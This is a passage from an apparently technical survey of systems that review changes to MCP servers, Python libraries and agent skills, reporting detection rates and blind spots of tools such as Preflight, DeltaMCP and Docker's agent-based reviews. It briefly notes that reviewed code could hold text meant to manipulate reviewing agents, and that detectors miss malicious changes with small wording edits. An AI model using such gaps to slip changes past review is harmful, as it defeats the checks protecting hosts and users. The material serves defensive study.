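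Finding the code behind each tool, which a profile does for one path at a time, may be easier to automate. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a program that finds each tool's handler function and extracts the related code. The study covered 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers. A person or another program would still have to work out what the extracted code can do.

### Reviews triggered by a change

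Some systems examine the differences between releases. Docker (2025) ties each server it builds for its MCP catalog to an exact revision of the source code. Every night, a program checks for newer revisions and proposes updates. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, then review the changes and assign a risk level, and a person makes the final decision.

Docker keeps the agents away from the internet and from its own credentials, because the code under review could contain text that manipulates them. By December 2025, the reviews had found logic errors with security implications but nothing malicious. Docker doesn't report how often the reviews miss problems or raise false alarms. Its risk levels also differ from consequence labels, since a legitimate new option to delete files might be low risk in a security review and still require a new approval tier.

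*Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) compares what two releases of a Python library do when they run. A language model writes short programs that call the functions a particular application uses. *Preflight* runs these programs in a sandbox with the old and new releases, then looks for new network addresses, file writes and other operations.

The system flagged compromised releases in four of five tests based on real attacks. In the fifth, the release passed because the application never reached the harmful code in LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. The system flagged the same release when another application used the affected part, so a host shouldn't reuse one application's result for another.

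All 100 harmless packages in a separate test passed. Even when the system flagged an attack, it sometimes missed part of what the malicious code was supposed to do. In the compromised `ctx` package, it detected a new network address but missed the expected reads of environment variables. The new address was enough for a warning, but a consequence label needs the full list of effects.

*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) tested a system that compares agent skills' permissions, tools, dependencies and instruction wording. The system caught all 100 malicious updates constructed for the test, but at its default setting it also flagged 37 of 100 harmless ones. With a looser threshold, it flagged five harmless updates and still caught every malicious one.

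The looser threshold may not work as well on real updates. Checks on publishers, dependencies, permissions and tools caught 80 of the malicious updates, so the system had to catch only the other 20 by their wording. Those instructions differed greatly from the originals, with similarity scores of at most 0.46 against a threshold of 0.70. A real edit might only change "copy the invoice" to "move the invoice", which would change the effect but leave the text very similar.

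A host could also save work by re-analyzing only the tools that changed. *DeltaMCP* (Pujara et al., 2026) regenerates only the parts of an MCP server affected by a difference between two versions of an API specification. The paper compares the quality of the resulting code and the computing resources used, not the accuracy of labels. A host that used this shortcut to update labels would miss changes that don't appear in the specification, such as Stripe's refunds for canceled orders.

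*BreakGuard* (2026) similarly warns that if a language model writes tests only for the library calls that changed between two versions, the tests are likely to miss changes in behavior. It therefore tests every place where a program calls the library. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) describes a scanner that saves each result for comparison with the next, but the scanner skips outside libraries, so it would miss changes there too.

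Storing the facts behind each label may be a better way to limit the work. *EA-Graph* (2026) links a coding agent's verified claims to the parts of a program that support them. It points out that a map of functions and variables can be too coarse, because a single entry in a table may change while the table keeps its name. The default for `private` is a fact of this kind. A host could store the default with its label for `create_repository` and check it in every release, but would still need a wider analysis to find effects nobody had recorded.
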